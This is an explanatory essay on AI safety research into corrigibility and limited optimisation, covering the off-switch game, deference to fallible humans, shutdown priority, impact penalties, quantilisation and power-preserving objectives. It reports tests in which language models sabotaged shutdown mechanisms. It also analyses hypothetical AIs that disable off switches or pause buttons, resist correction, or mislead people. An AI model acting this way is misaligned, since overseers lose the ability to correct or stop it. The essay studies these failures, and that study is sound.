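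Anthropic guides the behaviour of its Claude models with a written set of principles that it calls a constitution. Halpern and colleagues argue that this approach moves the problem of combining preferences up a level. Somebody still has to choose the principles, and somebody or something has to decide what to do when they conflict.

There is limited evidence that models follow these documents. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (2026) that OpenAI acknowledged its current models don't yet fully reflect the updated Spec and said it is exploring new training methods. For an earlier version, the company tested models on AI-generated prompts that experts had reviewed, and ran a pilot study with more than 1,000 users. Maginative's *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI's New Model Spec Update* reports that early results showed improvement.

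In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that many of OpenAI's new examples have obvious answers and so fail to teach a model or a reader what to do in difficult cases. A model could handle all of those easy examples correctly and still choose badly when a council's instructions conflict with its residents' interests. To find out whether it would, developers would need to test models on such conflicts and compare their choices with what the residents themselves would want.

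## What can protect people when the AI's objective stays imperfect?

Better training may bring an AI's ranking closer to people's, but some difference will probably remain. People can still limit the harm if the AI lets them overrule it, if they can correct its objective along the way, or if it doesn't pursue that objective as hard as it can.

### Why would an AI let people switch it off?

An AI that is certain of its objective has a reason to resist shutdown, because it can't achieve anything once it is off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) considers an AI that aims to serve a person but is unsure what they want. The AI can take an action at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the person to allow it or switch the AI off.

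Suppose an AI assigns an action a 60% chance of being worth 10 to people and a 40% chance of being worth −10. Acting has an expected utility of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2, and switching off has a utility of 0. If the AI lets a well-informed person decide, that person allows the action when it is good and switches the AI off when it is bad. Waiting for that decision has an expected utility of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, so the AI does best by leaving its off switch working.

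Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the person always decides correctly, waiting for that decision is never worse for the AI than acting immediately or switching itself off. Waiting is strictly better if the AI thinks the action could turn out either good or bad. The advantage comes entirely from what the person knows. If acting were worth 2 on average, and lightning struck the off switch 40% of the time whether or not the action was good, waiting would be worth only 0.6 × 2 = 1.2, and the AI would do better to act.

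Human error weakens this advantage. If the person makes the wrong decision with probability *q*, waiting is worth 6 − 10*q*, which is better than acting only if *q* is below 40%, the AI's own chance of being wrong if it acts. When the possible gain and loss are equal, as they are here, the AI should wait only for someone less likely to be wrong than it is.

An overconfident AI applies the same rule and gets the wrong answer. If it is 95% sure that the action is good, it will wait only for someone who errs less than 5% of the time. Suppose the true chance that the action is good is still 60% and the person errs 10% of the time. The AI acts immediately, and people get 2 on average instead of the 5 they would have got if it had waited.

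For an AI whose estimate of the action's value follows a bell curve with mean *μ* and variance *σ*², the advantage of waiting is

*σ*² × *R* − |*μ*| × *C*.

*R* measures how strongly the person's willingness to allow the action depends on its true value, and *C* is the chance that the person overrules the AI's best guess. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool. The car has little uncertainty about what it should do, so *σ*² is small. A toddler pressing a big red button reveals very little about the car's driving, so *R* is small too. The car should therefore keep going even if the toddler presses the button.

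Designers could make an AI wait more often by making it less sure of itself, but it would then ask about everything. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) notes that such an AI would be too inefficient to be useful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that people get the most value when the AI's uncertainty matches the evidence it has. Extra uncertainty reduces that value more when the AI has many actions to choose from.

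The game also assumes that the AI can learn what people want only by waiting for their decision. If it could learn this some other way, it might disable the switch, find out what they want, and then decide for itself. *The Veto Variable* (2026) cites a result by Milli and colleagues that an AI with a good model of a fallible person's preferences can serve that person better by acting on those preferences than by following literal instructions. But an AI with a bad model, and too much confidence in it, would disobey for the same reason.

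### What if the AI learns from people's choices?

In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) add a learning step. The AI estimates a person's utilities from a set of choices the person has made, then proposes something new. The person is "boundedly rational", which here means they sometimes pick the worse of two options when the two are close in utility.

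If the AI treats its estimate as certain, deferring to a person who sometimes makes mistakes is never its best choice. If asking also takes a little time or effort, the AI won't defer even to someone who never makes mistakes, because it expects to learn nothing from the answer.

In 1,000 simulations, the AI saw a person make 30 error-prone choices and estimated the person's utilities in one of four ways. When it kept only a single best estimate, as a standard neural network would, it never deferred. The other three methods tracked uncertainty with varying accuracy but led to similar decisions. Even a rough measure of uncertainty may therefore be enough, at least for an AI that actually maximises expected utility. *The Oversight Game* (2025) instead has the AI learn from rewards when to act and when to ask. This AI doesn't need built-in uncertainty, but it will defer only as often as it has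 learned to from those rewards.

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) shows that the way developers collect preferences can make people look less reliable than they are. Suppose a resident judges two projects on health and fairness. The first project scores 10 for health and 2 for fairness, and the second scores 4 and 7. If the resident weights the two criteria equally, the first project wins by 6 to 5.5. If they weight health at 40% the next day, the second wins by 5.8 to 5.2.

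The resident hasn't made a mistake on either day, since nothing has settled how much each criterion should count. But an AI that assumes a single utility function will treat the reversal as an error, and if it is also sure of its estimate, it will stop deferring. The usual method of training language models on human feedback makes this problem more likely because it requires annotators to choose one of two responses.

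Benavoli and colleagues suggest letting people say that they can't compare two options, and having the AI learn a separate utility function for each criterion. They prove that, with this approach, no other choice beats deferring to a rational person on every criterion. This is weaker than the original guarantee, because there may also be no choice that beats acting alone on every criterion. In that case the theorem doesn't determine what the AI will do.

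Having several AIs complicates deference in a different way. *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop, 2025) models two AIs that can each ask a human supervisor. A more reliable supervisor makes both AIs more willing to ask if each one's best action doesn't depend on what the other does. But it can make an AI less willing to ask if the two might be in a situation like rock-paper-scissors, where each one's best action depends on the other's.

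Dable-Heath and colleagues also model an AI that defends a computer network against an attacker. If the AI's supervisor is always right, almost any doubt about which action is better gives the AI a reason to ask. If the supervisor guesses at random, the AI never does better by asking. They expect AIs to defer less in realistic systems with more possible actions, because a fallible supervisor's answer is then less informative.

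### Can obedience come first?

People could rely less on an AI's judgement of them if it obeyed a shutdown command whatever it believed. A finite bonus for obeying won't guarantee obedience. If obeying is worth 100 points and each completed task is worth 1, the AI will ignore the command whenever doing so lets it complete more than 100 extra tasks. An infinite bonus would make all obedient plans infinitely good, so the AI would have no reason to prefer the useful ones.

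Benavoli and colleagues propose that the AI rank plans strictly by obedience first and consider its tasks only to break ties. This abandons the continuity axiom, because no number of completed tasks can make up for even a tiny chance of disobedience. The AI's preference between being on and off also has to depend on the command. An AI that always preferred to be off would try to get people to press the shutdown button, and one that always preferred to be on would try to stop them.

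Strict priorities work badly when outcomes are uncertain. An AI that put "do not kill" above everything else might refuse to drive, since every journey carries some risk of a fatal accident. Benavoli and colleagues think shutdown is an easier case because the instruction is clear and people can prepare for its consequences, for example by having a pilot ready to take over from an autopilot.

Developers would still have to get the AI to adopt the priority, and telling it to do so doesn't guarantee that it will. Benavoli and colleagues cite tests by Schlatter and colleagues in which several language models available in 2025, including GPT-5 and Grok 4, sometimes sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to finish a task. Most of the models resisted more often when the instruction to allow shutdown was in the system prompt, where developers put instructions that are supposed to take precedence over the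 user's.

### Correcting the objective along the way

People who can still intervene can leave an AI running, switch it off, or change its objective. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that a fixed, incomplete proxy objective can become very harmful, but they also present several more hopeful results for cases where designers replace the proxy at regular intervals.

If designers know nothing about how the AI will behave between updates, their safest choice is to switch it off immediately, because it might destroy much of something they value for a tiny gain in its score. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume that the AI is "efficient", meaning that it takes resources from an attribute its proxy objective omits only to increase the attributes the proxy includes.

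They then define an attribute's sensitivity as the utility people gain from a little more of it, divided by the resources needed to provide it. In the earlier content recommendation example, an attribute at level *s* has a sensitivity of 1/(2*s*). Revenue and engagement both start at level 3, so each has a sensitivity of 1/6, while diversity and well-being start at level 6 and have a sensitivity of 1/12. If the proxy contains the most sensitive attributes, small improvements in the score are guaranteed to make people better off. The original proxy of revenue and engagement was therefore the right one to start with.

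If the system takes equally from diversity and well-being, the guarantee lasts until all four attributes reach 5, which is the best state for people. The designers must then stop the system. If it takes only from diversity, the guarantee ends at about (4.6, 4.6, 4.6, 6), where three attributes are equally sensitive and a proxy limited to two attributes can't include all three. People's total is then about 19.9, compared with a maximum of 20.

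For this to work, designers must know which attributes matter most at each stage, even if they can't measure them precisely. The AI must also change the world slowly enough for them to react, and it must not interfere with their corrections. An AI that resisted shutdown would probably resist a new objective as well.

Another approach is to hold every omitted attribute fixed. With diversity and well-being kept at 6, the system can raise revenue and engagement only to about 3.7 each, for a total of 19.5. Any increase in its score then benefits people, provided that the proxy values the included attributes as people do when the omitted ones stay at their current levels.

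Combining the two methods gives a stronger result. At each update, the designers put the most and least sensitive attributes in the proxy and have the AI hold everything else fixed. In the example, the AI could first trade diversity for revenue until both were at 5, then trade well-being for engagement in the same way. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this process converges to the best state for people if returns diminish suitably. However, it is hard to get an AI to hold fixed the many things that nobody has written down.

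### Optimising less

An impact penalty lowers the AI's score when it changes the world, which gives it a reason to leave alone even the things its objective omits. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe a proposal by Armstrong and Levinstein to measure impact by comparing the likely state of the world with what it would have been if the AI had never existed. Other researchers have tried to learn a measure of impact from demonstrations.

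The penalty has to be the right size. Suppose the recommendation system's penalty is a weight times the sum of the squared changes in all four attributes since the start.

| Weight of the penalty | Revenue and engagement | Diversity and well-being | People's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.5 each | 6 each | 19 |
| 1/6 | 5 each | 5 each | 20 |
| 0.01 | 7.0 each | 0.8 each | 15.6 |
| 0 | 7.1 each | 0 each | 14.1 |

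A heavy penalty on the changes an AI causes prevents some of the improvement people wanted, while a light one hardly protects them. Designers can't easily find the right weight if they can't measure people's total utility. The penalty must also cover changes in diversity and well-being, although designers don't have to specify whether those changes are good. This makes the penalty easier to write than a complete objective, but it also makes the AI avoid helpful changes as much as harmful ones.

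Quantilisation limits how hard an AI searches for a high score by having it choose at random among good options instead of always taking the best one. For example, an AI might consider 1,000 plans of the kind people would ordinarily make, rank them by its own objective, and pick one at random from the top 100. Eckersley cites a 2016 paper by Taylor for this kind of rule.

If one of the 1,000 plans is a disaster that the AI mistakenly ranks first, a maximiser will always choose it. A quantiliser that picks at random from the top tenth will choose it 1% of the time. In general, this method can't make any plan more than ten times as likely as it would be if the AI picked at random from all the plans, however badly the AI misjudges that plan.

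The AI gives up some performance in return. If its scores follow a bell curve, the best of 1,000 plans will score about 3.2 standard deviations above average, while plans in the top tenth will average about 1.8 above. The protection also weakens with repetition, since a 1% chance of disaster in each of 100 independent decisions gives a 63% chance of at least one. It also depends on the original plans being safe. If 5% of them were disastrous, half of the top tenth could be.

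### Leaving some comparisons undecided

Any complete ranking of populations breaks some principle that people firmly hold, so Eckersley proposes an AI that leaves some comparisons open in one of two ways.

Under a partial ordering, the AI can judge one outcome better than another, judge them equal, or treat them as incomparable. Eckersley proves that leaving one comparison undecided isn't enough to avoid the contradictions. In the earlier example with four populations, if the AI leaves only the comparison between P and S undecided, the other three still imply that S is better than P. The AI must therefore leave at least two of the four comparisons undecided.

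The other way is to give each comparison a probability, such as a 70% chance that P is better than S. The AI then acts as if one complete ranking is correct but it doesn't know which. Every complete ranking breaks at least one of the four principles, so the chances of breaking each one add up to at least 100%, and at least one principle has a 25% or higher chance of being broken.

Eckersley lists several things an AI could do when its options are incomparable, including doing nothing, asking a person, choosing at random, treating the options as equally good, and looking for a clearly better one. None, Eckersley says, is ideal. A hospital that does nothing while it decides between two patients may lose both. Asking a person works only if that person has time to answer and understands what is at stake, and Eckersley notes that human supervisors often miss important principles.

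Treating incomparable options as equal can leave people with a result they would all agree is worse. Suppose an AI can't compare a library with either new water pipes or a slightly cheaper, worse set of pipes. It might swap the good pipes for the library, and then the library for the worse pipes. It could avoid this by remembering what it had already turned down.

Probabilities make it easier to set a rule for when the AI should ask. It could take the option most likely to be best if that option led by at least the margin its designers had chosen, and otherwise ask. With a margin of 30 percentage points, it would choose P over S if P had a 70% chance of being better (a 40-point lead), but ask if the chance were 60% (a 20-point lead).

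Eckersley also conjectures that powerful AIs with uncertain objectives won't try to disempower others unless those others threaten a wide range of objectives. If this is true, moral uncertainty would help protect people from being disempowered, as well as from bad decisions about populations. But nobody has proved it, and an AI could be unsure about many things while being quite sure that it needed more computing power.

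### Protecting people's power to choose

An AI could also aim to keep people able to pursue their own goals, whatever those turn out to be. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, propose an objective of this kind. Their AI doesn't try to find out what anyone actually wants. It considers many goals a person might have and estimates the probability, *V*, that the person could achieve each one, given what they know, the mistakes they tend to make and how others behave. The person's power, in bits, is

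*W* = log₂(*V*₁^*ζ* + *V*₂^*ζ* + …).

The parameter *ζ* determines how much the AI favours reliability. If *ζ* is 2, someone who can choose between two certain outcomes has log₂(1 + 1) = 1 bit of power. Someone who can choose between two coin tosses, with four possible outcomes in all, has log₂(4 × ¼) = 0 bits. The AI therefore has a reason to reduce uncertainty.

To combine people's power, the AI adds up −2^(−*W*) for everyone, where *W* is each person's power in bits. Reducing one person from 1 bit to 0 lowers the sum by a half, while raising someone else from 1 bit adds less than a half, however powerful they become. The AI therefore won't take away one person's last real choice to empower any one other person, but it may do so to empower several. If two others each rise from 1 bit to 3, the sum rises by 0.75, which outweighs the 0.5 lost.

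Each *V* is a probability, so it can't exceed 1, and nobody can dominate the sum just by wanting something intensely. Another adjustment discourages the AI from sacrificing people's power now for much more of it later. The AI also maximises only "softly", choosing better options more often without always taking the best. With the setting Heitzig and Potham used in their test, it would choose an option valued at −1 over one valued at −2 with odds of 32 to 1.

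In the simple situations analyzed, such an AI would usually divide resources equally and limit the number of options it offered, because people make more mistakes with a long list. If a person gave the wrong command 10% of the time, it might ask for confirmation twice before obeying.

A less comforting prediction is that the AI might disable its own pause button if it thought it was very useful to people, because a pause would deprive them of its help. It might also mislead people about how others would behave, if this helped them achieve more of their goals. It could gain more power than the people it helped, for example by doing research that only it could understand. Heitzig and Potham say it isn't clear that all such effects are undesirable, since they occur only when they increase people's total power. Someone who values the truth, or the ability to stop an AI, for its own sake would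 disagree.

The only experiment used a small grid with one simulated person and one robot. The person wanted to reach a square behind a locked door. The robot didn't know this, but in all five training runs it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way. This shows that the objective can produce helpful behaviour even when the robot doesn't know the person's goal. The grid had only one person and no pause button, so the experiment didn't test how the AI would treat inequality or whether it would disable a pause button.

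*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) develops the same approach for whole populations. An older measure of "empowerment" is based on how much information a person's actions carry about what happens next. The paper criticises that measure for ignoring people's mistakes and offering no way to combine different people's power. But any measure of power is still a proxy for what people want. A resident who wants clean water may care much more about getting the pipes than about having three projects to choose from.

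### How the safeguards depend on one another

Several of these methods fail together because they depend on the AI accepting human input. An AI that leaves comparisons undecided may need to ask people, which helps only if it accepts their answer. Updating a proxy also requires the AI to accept correction, and people can't enforce either once they have lost their leverage over it. Impact penalties and quantilisation don't need anyone to intervene at the crucial moment, but they reduce what the AI can achieve.

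| Safeguard | Works if | Main failure |
|---|---|---|
| Deferring to people | The AI knows how unsure it should be, and people are less likely to be wrong than it is | An overconfident AI stops asking |
| Strict priority for shutdown | Training instils the priority, and stopping is safe | People notice the problem too late |
| Updating the proxy | People know what matters most at each stage, and the AI is slow and efficient | The AI outpaces or resists correction |
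| Holding omitted attributes fixed | The AI can tell what it must leave alone | It affects something nobody listed |
| Impact penalty | The penalty has the right size and covers what people value | The AI does too little good or too much harm |
| Quantilisation | The original plans are almost all safe | Small risks add up over many decisions |
| Undecided comparisons | The AI has a good way to act when it can't rank its options | It stalls, or chooses badly anyway |
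| Protecting human power | The AI predicts people well, and power is a good guide to what they value | It deceives people or disables its pause button to "empower" them |
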